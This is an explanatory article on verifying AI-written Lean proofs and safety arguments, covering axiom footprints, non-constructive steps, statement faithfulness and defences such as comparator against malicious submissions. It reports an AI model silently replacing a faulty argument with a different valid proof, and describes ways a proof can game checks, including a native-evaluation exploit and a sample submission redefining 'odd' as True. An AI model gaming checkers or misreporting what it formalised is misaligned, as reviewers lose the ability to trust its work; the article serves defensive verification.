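# Checking AI-written proofs and safety arguments, with their non-constructive steps flagged

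## What a machine-checked proof establishes and what makes a step non-constructive

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must hold if certain starting assumptions hold. Traditionally, mathematicians accepted a proof once others had read it and found no gap. AI systems now write proofs faster than people can read them, and some are too long for people to read at all. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 is 17 million lines of code long, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI systems also draft arguments that a piece of software, or another AI system, is safe to use. A mathematician who wants to build on a theorem, or an engineer who has to approve a deployment, may therefore have to decide whether to rely on an argument that no person has read.

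Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq, Agda and Isabelle, can do much of the checking. They are programs in which people and AI systems write statements and proofs in a form that a machine can check step by step. The check establishes whether the conclusion follows, but even a correct proof may contain nothing a person can use. It may show that some object exists, or that one of two cases holds, without identifying the object or the case. Such steps are called non-constructive. The practice of looking for them alongside the usual checks has no standard name. It draws on proof-assistant tools, constructive mathematics (which accepts an existence claim only together with a way of finding the object) and safety assurance, the branch of engineering concerned with showing that systems are acceptably safe.

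### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Work in a proof assistant starts with a statement. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, the notes of a lecture at MIT, show how to state and prove that 3 is odd. Lightly adapted, their example takes three lines:

```lean
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 :=
  ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line is a definition: a natural number n is odd if there exists a k with n = 2k + 1. The middle line states the theorem. The last line proves it with the number 1 and a command, `decide`, that makes Lean confirm by calculation that 3 = 2 · 1 + 1. The proof would fail with 2 in place of 1, since 2 · 2 + 1 is 5.

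It makes no difference whether a student worked out the 1 or an AI system found it by trying numbers at random for an hour. Longer proofs rely on tactics, which are programs, such as `decide`, that search for part of the argument. Lean translates whatever they find into a proof object, a derivation in a small core language with every step spelt out. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, uses the term "elaboration" for this translation from the convenient notation people type into a much simpler theory.

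The kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof, runs only once the proof is finished. The opening page of Lean's manual describes it as doing nothing except check proof objects. A bug in a tactic can waste hours or produce a broken proof object, but the kernel will reject that object.

The kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks types. In Lean, every proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type, just as 7 is a term of the type of natural numbers. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To accept `three_is_odd`, the kernel must confirm that the object built from the number 1 and the calculation has the type `odd 3`. Freer and Subramanian say the main Lean kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, and compare the arrangement to certificates in cryptography, where a small program checks the result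 of a search that nobody needs to trust.

This is why the design suits AI-written proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users do not have to trust the program that looks for a proof, however complex it is, because the program has to deliver its result in the kernel's language. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* gives another reason for building a proof assistant this way, which is that the proof object is ordinary data, so other people can store it and run a separate checker on it later.

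A machine-checked proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to count: the logic, the axioms, the kernel, the surrounding software and the reading of the statement. Kernels occasionally have bugs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports one that threatened soundness and has since been fixed. The kernel also checks the proof against the theorem as written, which may differ from the theorem its writer had in mind. Acceptance therefore establishes only that the formal statement follows from the given definitions and axioms.

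### Lean's three axioms, and the placeholder "sorry"

An axiom is a statement that a system takes as given. Lean's core logic needs very few, and ordinary mathematics in Lean adds three more. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual describes these three as known to be consistent.

Propositional extensionality (`propext`) and quotient soundness (`Quot.sound`) are axioms that only add equations. `propext` makes two propositions equal whenever each implies the other, so "n is even" can replace "n + 1 is odd" anywhere, and vice versa. `Quot.sound` applies to objects built by treating different things as the same. For instance, the integers can be built from pairs of natural numbers, with (a, b) standing for a − b. The axiom makes related pairs, such as (1, 3) and (5, 7), give the same integer, in this case −2.

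The axiom of choice (`Classical.choice`) produces a member of a type from a proof that the type has at least one, without specifying which member or giving a procedure for finding it. *Axioms and Computation*, a chapter of an introductory Lean textbook, uses the word "magically" for this. Lean cannot run a definition that gets its data this way, and requires the author to mark it `noncomputable`.

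Developers also use a placeholder, `sorry`, for a proof they have not written yet. Lean accepts the theorem with a warning, so they can keep working on the rest of a long project. The placeholder relies on another axiom, `sorryAx`, which supplies a proof of any statement. With it a developer can "prove" that 2 = 5, and the kernel accepts the proof because 2 = 5 does follow from that axiom.

The warning is easy to miss because, if the `sorry` is in an earlier lemma, the editor still shows its marks of success beside the final theorem, according to Lean's guide to validating proofs. The command `#print axioms` lists a theorem's axiom footprint, which is the set of axioms it depends on, directly or through other theorems. The footprint of a finished proof should contain at most the three standard axioms. Freer and Subramanian run the command on a small theorem, that encrypting one bit twice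 with the same key gives back the original bit, and get only `propext`. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the proof or a theorem it depends on is unfinished. An unfamiliar name means that someone has added an axiom, and the theorem is then only as trustworthy as that axiom.

It is normal for a proof to depend on all three standard axioms and no others, and this is no reason to doubt the theorem. The list of axioms doesn't settle whether the proof is constructive, but the constructive tradition has a precise test for that.

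### What counts as a constructive proof

Around 1890 David Hilbert gave a non-constructive proof that every algebraic object in a certain family has a finite set of generators. The proof didn't show how to find them, and his colleague Paul Gordan complained that it was theology. Hermann Weyl later wrote that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer built a mathematics that did without such proofs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* tells this history and sets out the interpretation of the logical words that constructive mathematicians now broadly accept.

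On the constructive reading, a proof of "P or Q" is either a proof of P or a proof of Q, so it shows which of the two holds. A proof of "there exists an x with property P" gives a method for computing a particular x, called the witness, and shows that this x has the property. A proof of "not P" derives a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, from the assumption that P. A proof is therefore constructive if it supplies a witness for each existence claim and shows which side of each "either/or" claim holds. For example, the proof that 3 is odd is constructive, with 1 as the witness, because 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

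The reading of "not" causes the most confusion. Constructive mathematics forbids only one use of proof by contradiction, though people often say it forbids the method entirely. To show that no fraction equals √2, a constructive mathematician may assume that one does and derive an absurdity, because that is what proving a "not" means. But they may not assume that no object of some kind exists, derive an absurdity, and conclude that such an object exists. That argument refutes only the claim that there is no such object, without producing a witness.

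Classical mathematics uses the law of excluded middle, which says that for every statement P, either P or not P is true. Read constructively, the law means that we have a method for settling every statement one way or the other. We do have one for the statement that 1,000,003 is prime, since anyone can check by trying the smaller numbers as divisors. The encyclopedia contrasts this sort of case with the Collatz conjecture, unsolved as of 2025, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. To assert constructively that the conjecture either holds or does not, one would need a proof or a refutation. Constructive mathematicians do not say that excluded middle is false, but they decline to use it for statements that nobody knows how to decide.

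Lean's library derives the law of excluded middle from choice and the other two axioms, rather than assuming it as a separate axiom. Lean's textbook presents the argument, which is known as Diaconescu's theorem. For any proposition p, the argument defines two collections of propositions, U and V. U contains every x such that x is True or p holds, and V contains every x such that x is False or p holds. Neither is empty, because True belongs to U and False belongs to V, so choice gives a member u of U and a member v of V.

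Since u and v belong to their respective collections, either p holds, or u is True and v is False, in which case u and v differ. If p holds, every proposition belongs to both collections, so they are the same collection. Choice then makes the same pick both times, so u and v are equal. Hence if u and v differ, p cannot hold. Either way we have "p or not p".

The argument never used the content of p, which could be the Collatz conjecture or a claim about the weather. The decision came entirely from picking, which is why constructive mathematicians are as suspicious of a general power to pick members from collections as they are of excluded middle. This is also why `Classical.choice` appears in the footprint of a Lean theorem even when its author assumed only that a statement is either true or false.

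### One theorem, proved both ways

A standard example makes the difference concrete. The claim is that there are irrational numbers a and b such that a^b is rational. (A rational number is one that equals a fraction of whole numbers.)

The well-known short proof looks at the number √2^√2 and goes as follows.

1. √2 is irrational.
2. Either √2^√2 is rational, or it is irrational.
3. If it is rational, take a = √2 and b = √2, and we are done.
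4. If it is irrational, take a = √2^√2 and b = √2. Then a^b = √2^(√2 · √2) = √2^2 = 2, which is rational.
5. In either case the numbers exist.

Line 2 is the classical step: a step that uses excluded middle, choice or an equivalent principle without supplying the witness or the decision. Everything else in the proof is ordinary calculation. Because line 2 doesn't establish which case holds, line 5 doesn't identify which pair works. The proof shows that b is √2 and that a is either √2 (about 1.414) or √2^√2 (about 1.633), so a reader cannot get the value of a to three decimal places from it.

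The constructive proof gives the pair explicitly: a = √2 and b = log₂ 9. Here log₂ 9 is the power to which 2 must be raised to get 9, roughly 3.17. Since √2 = 2^(1/2), a^b is 2 raised to half of log₂ 9. Half of log₂ 9 is log₂ 3, because 9 = 3², so a^b = 2^(log₂ 3) = 3.

It remains to check that both numbers are irrational. The argument for √2 is familiar. If log₂ 9 equalled m/n for positive whole numbers m and n, then 2^m would equal 9^n, which is impossible because 2^m is even and 9^n is odd. Both arguments are by contradiction, but they are constructively valid because "irrational" here means "not equal to any fraction".

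Both proofs establish the same statement, and a classical mathematician can be equally certain of it after either, but only the explicit proof identifies a specific pair. The case-split proof can be repaired to give one too. √2^√2 is irrational, as the encyclopedia notes, so the case in line 4 is the one that holds. Proving this requires a separate and much harder theorem, and nothing in the short proof suggests it. A step like line 2 therefore shows an auditor where to look for the missing information, but it is not an error.

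Where a classical step occurs matters as much as whether there is one. Lean's manual has a small program, `nextOdd`, that returns a number unchanged if it is odd and returns the next number if it is even. The program comes with a proof that its answer is always right, and that proof depends on all three standard axioms, including choice. The program still runs, returning 5 for both 4 and 5. Lean discards proofs when it compiles a program, so classical reasoning about the answer doesn't interfere with computing it.

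A general inverse for functions, by contrast, uses a classical step to produce the data itself, so Lean will not compile it. Suppose f never sends two inputs to the same output. Given some b, the inverse returns the a with f(a) = b if there is one, and a fixed default value if there isn't. Lean's textbook defines it using choice twice, first to decide whether such an a exists and then to pick it. This is a valid function in classical mathematics, but no program can compute it for every f. With infinitely many inputs to try, the search for a may never end, and no stage of the search would justify giving up.

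### Safety arguments, and two questions to keep apart

A safety argument is a structured argument from evidence and assumptions to the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The argument and its evidence together form a safety case. Some claims in the argument follow from others. The rest are premises, which are claims about the world that are assumed or supported by evidence.

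A company might use the following argument to show that former employees cannot open its payroll files. Every request for a payroll file goes through the access program, which refuses a request if any deny rule applies to it. The personnel department adds a deny rule for each employee on the day they leave. So from that day on, the program refuses all of that person's requests for payroll files.

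A proof assistant can check the claim about the access program because that claim is about code. Freer and Subramanian prove a toy version in Lean, showing that their function `authorize` returns deny if any decision in a list is deny. The claims about the personnel department and the route that requests take are premises that no kernel can check. If either is false, the conclusion may be false even if the proof is correct.

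In the toy version defined in the notes, `authorize` works down the list, skips every "allow", and stops at the first "deny". If it reaches the end without finding one, it also returns deny, so it returns deny for every list, including a list of nothing but allows. The theorem is true and the proof is valid, but a company that installed this program would lock both former employees and the payroll department out of the payroll files.

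Anyone deciding whether to rely on a theorem or a safety argument therefore needs to know whether the result is true and, separately, whether its proof supplies something that a person or a program can compute or use. The kernel, the axiom footprint and a careful reading of the statement help answer the first question, while constructive analysis helps answer the second. A classical step does not affect whether the result is true, at least for anyone who accepts classical logic, as nearly all mathematicians do. It becomes a flagged step when somebody names it and keeps it visible wherever the result is used, so that later users know what the proof does not supply.

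Suppose an AI system proves, from agreed premises, that some alarm threshold for a security monitor keeps both missed attacks and false alarms below 1 per cent. It does so by assuming that no threshold works and deriving a contradiction, and the kernel accepts the proof. The proof is enough for a regulator who only wants to know whether the monitor can meet the target, but it doesn't give the engineer a threshold to enter in the configuration file.

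## Checking that the formal statement matches the claim

The theorem about `authorize` was true, but it did not require the program to let anybody in. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, an introduction to Lean for control engineers, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) warn that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements". Checking an AI-written proof therefore starts with reading the statement.

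After Lean has verified a result, readers still have to ask whether the formal theorem matches the claim, whether the published prose proof is correct, and whether the two proofs make the same argument. If the formal theorem matches the claim, the result is true even if the prose proof is wrong. People who want to learn the method or cite an intermediate lemma also need the prose proof to be correct, and they can rely on the kernel's check for that only if the two proofs make the same argument.

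### How to read a formal statement

A reviewer should write the formal statement before looking at the AI system's version, because a plausible formula is easily mistaken for the expected one. Mejari and colleagues suggest first declaring the parameters and data, then defining the model, then stating the claim with `sorry` in place of the proof and a name for each assumption. Lean confirms that the statement is well formed, and the reviewer can compare it with the prose symbol by symbol. If the AI system's version looks different, the reviewer can try to prove in Lean that each version implies the other. The reviewer's version can also serve as a challenge file, which is a trusted file containing only the statement. A program compares the submitted proof against this file.

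Next, the reviewer unfolds every definition in the statement down to ones they trust, because a familiar name may follow an unfamiliar convention. In Lean, for instance, dividing by zero gives zero. Mejari and colleagues consider an engineer who estimates an unknown parameter θ by feeding in a signal φ, measuring the output y = φθ and dividing y by φ. When φ is 0, Lean evaluates the estimate to 0 whatever θ is, so the theorem that the estimate is exact needs the hypothesis φ ≠ 0.

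Such a convention can also hide a mistake, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show. Suppose an author defines n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n* + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lightly adapted, their Lean version is:

```lean
noncomputable def nStar : Nat :=
  sInf {n : Nat | ∀ x y : Nat, x + y ≠ n}
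noncomputable def r : Rat := 1 / (nStar + 1)
theorem square_r : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

There is no such n*, because every n equals n + 0. But `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 for the empty set. So in Lean n* is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that does not exist. The word `noncomputable` is a clue, because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, defines `sInf` by a classical case split on whether the set has a member.

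Next, the reviewer matches assumptions and conclusions in both directions. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives instructions for doing this, written for a language model but usable by a person. Every hypothesis in the Lean theorem should correspond to a condition in the paper under review or follow from the setting. Any other hypothesis is an added assumption. Every hypothesis in the paper under review, and every part of its conclusion, should also have a counterpart in Lean. If the paper states B and the Lean theorem proves only that A implies B, for some substantial A, the formal result is weaker. It is also weaker if it covers only one direction of an equivalence or one side of a bound.

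The order of "for every" and "there is" needs particular care. It is true that for every number there is a larger one, but swapping the two phrases gives the false claim that there is a number larger than every number. Venturim and colleagues found an error of this kind in APAP, a Lean project on sets of whole numbers with no three evenly spaced members. Theorem 1 of the paper gives a single constant c that works for all such sets. The Lean statement lets c depend on the set, which is a much weaker claim.

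A formal statement may need an added hypothesis because the prose claimed slightly too much. Mejari and colleagues formalised a lemma from Lennart Ljung's 1999 textbook on system identification, which concerns a filter that recovers the noise e(t) from a signal v(t). Lean required a justification for one step, which changed the order of an infinite double sum. The lemma turned out to hold with probability one but not for every noise sequence. For example, if v(t) = e(t) − ½e(t − 1) and e(t) is 2^(−t), then v(t) is 0 at every time and the filter returns 0 instead of e(t).

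### Vacuous theorems and known cases

A theorem is vacuous if nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Suppose the claim is that a server clears its queue whenever its load is between 10 and 50, and an AI system writes both inequalities the wrong way round:

```lean
theorem queue_clears (load queue : Nat)
    (h₁ : load < 10) (h₂ : 50 < load) : queue = 0 := by omega
```

If a theorem assumes that the load is both below 10 and above 50, its hypotheses contradict each other, and anything follows from them. Lean can then prove that the queue is empty, and the same proof would work if the theorem said that the queue held 7 jobs. The kernel accepts the proof, and the axiom footprint contains nothing unusual.

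The test for vacuity is to find values that meet all the hypotheses at once. With the inequalities the right way round, one line is enough:

```lean
example : ∃ load : Nat, 10 < load ∧ load < 50 := ⟨30, by decide⟩
```

The witness, a load of 30, shows that the corrected hypotheses can all hold at once. Failing to derive a contradiction from them would not show this. The reviewer can also use the witness to test the conclusion. A load of 30 and a queue of 7 satisfy the corrected hypotheses but refute the theorem, because nothing in the statement connects the queue to the load.

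Experts make these mistakes too. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a repository of formal statements of seven famous problems, and its maintainers record the errors found in them. Its version of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns geometric objects called varieties, was vacuous. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, contributed a test showing that only a variety with no points could meet the definition's requirements on points. Another part of the statement was so loosely specified that fixing only the first defect would have made the statement false. The repository's Yang–Mills statement included a contradictory axiom, so no theory could satisfy it until the maintainers corrected it in September 2026.

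The last step is to try special cases whose answers the reviewer already knows. The definition of `odd` should hold for 3 and fail for 4, and `authorize` should allow a request when every rule allows it. In the repository's statement of P versus NP, an error in one encoding put every yes-or-no problem into the class NP, which should contain only problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. Testing the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, would reveal this error, because no program can solve it and so it cannot belong to NP.

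Excluded middle can also make a formal statement trivial to prove. If someone poses "P = NP or P ≠ NP" as the theorem, Lean can prove it in one line without settling which alternative is true. The maintainers twice removed a combined target of this sort for the Navier–Stokes problem and now list the alternatives separately. They also ask that every change to a statement come with a test showing that the new version is not trivially provable or refutable.

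### When the Lean proof and the prose proof differ

Autoformalisation is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical prose into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. Often the AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts some proof of the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this doesn't test whether the system has kept the original argument.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra was given the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, together with a faulty proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who checked only that Lean accepted the code would have thought the faulty argument was sound.

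The model also replaced a valid argument. The claim was that if A is a real symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. The prose proof changed coordinates to make A diagonal. The model's Lean proof instead showed that this sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A.

The study's main case is the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean formalisation together, and Bastounis and colleagues compared individual estimates in the two.

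One estimate concerns functions F on a two-dimensional torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. The operator N differentiates in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes it. The paper bounds N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m by a constant times the size of F and its derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's estimate.

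The extra derivative comes from a sum over frequencies. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. Undoing N can enlarge the wave at k by a factor of about 1 + |k|, while controlling each extra derivative of F gives a factor of 1/(1 + |k|). With four extra derivatives, three of these factors are left over. The sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all pairs is finite because the number of pairs with |k| near R grows in proportion to R, so their total contribution shrinks like 1/R². The Lean proof uses a sum with the fourth power instead, which is also finite but requires one more derivative.

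In a second estimate, for pressure, the Lean bound depends on the gradient of a velocity difference, but the paper's bound does not. The Lean proof also uses different inequalities, and Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

They conclude that the Lean code does not verify the paper's proof, and that mathematicians should review the paper as carefully as any other. They explicitly make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. They don't dispute the theorem, writing that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

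According to the study's abstract, autoformalisation may offer "no confidence" in the original argument. This is logically right, since a valid proof of a theorem doesn't make another proof of it valid. But it seems a little strong as a judgement of the evidence in the case of the derivative estimate, where the Lean proof uses much the same method with a cruder sum. Anyone who cites that estimate should still know that Lean has checked the version with m + 5, and that the only support for the version with m + 4 is the paper's own proof.

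### Why no program can translate every statement faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a perfect translator is impossible, by generalising the example of n*. For each polynomial with whole-number coefficients in ten variables, n and x₁ to x₉, let n* be the smallest n for which no natural numbers x₁ to x₉ make the polynomial equal zero. A text that uses n* makes sense only if such an n exists, so a faithful translator would have to find out whether it does, and refuse to translate the text if it does not.

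Deciding whether n* exists is harder than the halting problem. Research on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to tell whether a polynomial equation has integer solutions, showed that any program can be encoded as an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. Deciding whether n* exists is therefore as hard as deciding whether a program runs forever on at least one of infinitely many inputs. Even a hypothetical machine that solved the halting problem could not do this in general.

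Definitions with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" give still harder problems, with no highest level. Bastounis and colleagues summarise this by calling faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem that a computer could solve by taking some fixed number of limits, one inside another. The halting problem needs one limit, in which the computer runs the program for longer and longer and answers "no" until the program stops.

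The result is about a translator that must give the right answer for every definition of this sort, but a reviewer has only one statement to check. For sums of two natural numbers, writing n as n + 0 was enough to show that n* does not exist. Similarly, no program can solve the halting problem, yet programmers often prove that a particular loop ends. A reviewer can also answer "I don't know", or ask the author to prove that n* exists before using it. Some cases will still be hard, because whether the defined number exists can depend on an open problem, but then the author's prose needs a proof of existence as much as the Lean version does.

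### Comparing papers with Lean code automatically

Having AI systems compare the statements, as one might for a paper with dozens of lemmas, can go badly wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean community discussion in which Jack McCarthy examined one of the books. Meta had reported formalising 56 per cent of its target statements, but McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error.

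LeanTrail, the system that Venturim and colleagues built, gives the language model a narrower job. It extracts each definition, lemma and theorem from the source of a paper, and a conventional search program picks out the 20 most similar declarations in the Lean code. The model then judges whether any of these states the same result or part of it. The model sees only the statements. A separate program traces each proof's dependencies to find any use of `sorry`, so a mistake by the model cannot turn an unproved result into a proved one. If the project has a blueprint, which is a plan of the formalisation in ordinary mathematical language, LeanTrail compares the paper with that too. It then puts each item in one of five states:

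| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Formalized | Lean has an equivalent statement with a complete proof |
| Statement only | Lean has an equivalent statement, but its proof is incomplete or of unknown status |
| Partial | The closest match covers only part of the result or adds a condition |
| Blueprint only | The plan has an equivalent statement, but the Lean code has no match |
| Missing | Neither has a match |

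To test LeanTrail, two people who know Lean agreed on the right state for 98 items from three projects. LeanTrail gave the same answer for 91.8 per cent of items with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5 per cent with GPT-6 Sol, averaged over three runs. A program that always answered "missing" would have scored 51 per cent.

Wrongly labelling an item as formalised is a more serious error for a reviewer than missing one that is. With Gemini, 17.9 per cent of the items that LeanTrail reported as formalised were not. With GPT-6 Sol, every such report was correct, but the system recognised only 52.4 per cent of the formalised items because the model treated harmless differences, such as a rounded threshold, as mismatches. These percentages are rough because the test included only seven formalised items. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm each "Formalized" label before anyone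 relies on it.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Yang–Mills result

A formal theorem can be true but weaker than a reader of the announcement would assume. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium Prize problem about it requires proving both that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

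On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced "a mathematically rigorous existence proof of certain interacting quantum field theories", according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* by Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University. OpenAI gave the work to five physicists to assess before the public could see it. David Gross led the group. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten.

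Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, having checked that the formalisation, about a million lines of Lean, corresponded to the existence problem. They published the code, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose proof. This was a reasonable division of labour, since a kernel can check a million lines but cannot check whether a statement captures the physics. Witten, who was not in the group, called the proof a "very important milestone", though it gives no insight into the mass gap.

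Critics object to how the announcement led people to understand "existence". According to HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the accompanying paper acknowledges that it does not prove that the infinite-volume limit is unique. To construct a Yang-Mills theory, one can start with a finite region of space and let it grow. A compactness argument may then show that some sequence of growing regions leads to a limit, without identifying the sequence or ruling out a different limit for another sequence. Under Jaffe and Witten's official problem description, this weak kind of existence does not solve the first part of the problem unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap.

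Woit argues that OpenAI's result is of exactly this kind, and in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he rejects the claim that it solves half the prize problem. He also objects to OpenAI's description of another part of the work as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics, because the construction has no Higgs field. He doesn't allege an error in the Lean proof. About a month after the announcement, the physicists responded to public criticism by releasing the prose proof and further assessments, but defended their decision to check the material first. Readers can cite the theorem for the existence of a limit, but not for the limit's uniqueness or for a mass gap.

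## Checking the proof itself when its author may be dishonest

Even when the formal statement is right, the proof may be wrong. The kernel should reject a bad proof, but building a submission also runs other parts of Lean. A Lean file can define its own tactics and notation, which are programs that Lean executes as it processes the file. A dishonest author can use them to change how a statement reads, enter a theorem in Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, or tamper with the reviewer's computer.

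The Lean manual separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is a precaution that applies whether or not the AI system intended to cheat. A system that keeps changing a file until Lean accepts it can exploit a bug by accident, and the resulting proof would not show that the theorem is true.

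The manual describes four checks, from weakest to strongest. It recommends the strongest, a tool called comparator, for any proof that might be malicious.

### Editor check marks and the axiom list

The weakest check is to look for two blue check marks beside the theorem in the editor. They mean that Lean can interpret the statement and that its kernel has accepted a proof of it. A build with `lake build`, Lean's build command, that gives no errors or warnings provides the same assurance. Both show that this theorem's own proof is finished and that no accidental bug in a tactic has made it invalid. But a reviewer who relies on the marks is still trusting the imported files.

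The next check is to run `#print axioms`, which reveals any `sorry` or added axiom that the theorem depends on, including those in imported files. This check still relies on the honesty of whoever wrote the imported files.

It also relies on the command working properly. According to Lean's release notes, `#print axioms` did not follow references from one axiom to another until a fix in 2025. As a result, it could leave out the axiom that marks a proof by native evaluation.

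### Native evaluation

Some proofs include long calculations, such as checking that none of the first ten million numbers is a counterexample. The kernel calculates slowly, so an author can request native evaluation with `decide +native`. Lean then compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom.

This is much faster, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, along with every piece of fast code that the library substitutes for a function's logical definition. If the fast code and the definition disagree on a single input, an author can use one to prove that the answer is 0 and the other to prove that it is not, and can then prove anything from that contradiction.

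Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes such a disagreement, which researchers at the security company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. A function for cutting up text gave different results on extreme inputs depending on whether Lean used its definition or its compiled version. The researchers used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor showed its blue check marks. The real formalisation, from Anthropic, is 13 million lines long. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days after it.

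The kernel was not at fault here. Anyone who ran `#print axioms` would have seen a warning in the output, which listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` after the three standard axioms.

The axioms a reviewer should look for depend on the version of Lean. Up to version 4.28, every use of native evaluation appeared in the list of axioms as the same entry, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, each native calculation has had its own axiom with `_native` in the name, and version 4.35 removed `Lean.trustCompiler`. A theorem that relies on 40 native calculations now has 40 extra entries instead of one, so a reviewer can see how much the proof relies on the compiler.

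According to the Lean manual, native evaluation is generally trustworthy inside an honest, well-tested tactic such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers. But the tools that run the stronger checks have no access to Lean's compiler, so they cannot verify these calculations. A proof that has to pass those checks therefore cannot use native evaluation.

### Replaying the compiled proof

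When Lean builds a file, it stores the theorems and proofs in a compiled `.olean` file. The tool lean4checker reads this file and rechecks its contents with the kernel. With the `--fresh` option, it also rechecks everything the file imports.

The replay catches theorems that a program added to Lean's records without the kernel's approval. It also catches bugs in how Lean keeps those records, for example when it processes several proofs at once. The manual suggests running the tool automatically whenever a project changes.

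Reservoir's *Deprecated*, a notice in Lean's package directory, says that Lean has included this tool as `leanchecker` since version 4.28 and that the separate version is obsolete. It adds that the tool is not an external verifier, because it uses Lean's own kernel. A bad proof that passed because of a bug in that kernel will therefore pass again.

The tool also assumes that the compiled file is correctly formatted, so an attacker might get past it with a deliberately malformed one. And the reviewer has to build the submission before running the tool, and building it executes any programs it contains. If one of those programs took control of the computer, no later check on that computer can be trusted.

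### Comparing the proof with a challenge file

Comparator deals with these problems by keeping the submission away from the final check. The reviewer first writes the challenge file on a computer they trust. For a theorem about odd numbers, it might be:

```lean
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem odd_mul (m n : Nat) (hm : odd m) (hn : odd n) :
    odd (m * n) := sorry
```

An honest author would keep the definition and supply a proof. If m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1, the witness for their product is 2ab + a + b. A dishonest author might submit this instead:

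```lean
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := True
theorem odd_mul (m n : Nat) (hm : odd m) (hn : odd n) :
    odd (m * n) := trivial
```

This version makes every number odd. The editor shows its check marks, `#print axioms` reports no axioms, and `leanchecker` finds nothing wrong, because the proof is valid even though the theorem is worthless. The trick is obvious in two lines but could easily go unnoticed in a million. Comparator rejects the submission because the definition of `odd` in it differs from the one in the challenge file.

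The reviewer runs `lake comparator --paranoid`, which does the following:

1. It builds the submission in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop the submission's programs from affecting anything outside.
2. It exports the finished proof as plain data and checks the format of that data outside the sandbox.
3. It confirms that the theorem and every definition behind it match the challenge file exactly.
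4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It has several independently written kernels check the proof, and accepts the proof only if all of them do.

Without the option `--paranoid`, comparator may use only Lean's official kernel. Lean now comes with five kernels: the official one, nanoda, which is written in Rust, lean4lean, which is written in Lean and partly verified, and two verified kernels called con-leche and con-ron. The sample configuration in comparator's older instructions on Reservoir turns nanoda off, so a team that copied it would rely on the official kernel alone.

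Jason Rute (2025) had proposed such a tool in the Lean community's online chat. Rute was willing to let it reject some valid proofs that it could not handle, as long as it never accepted a bad one.

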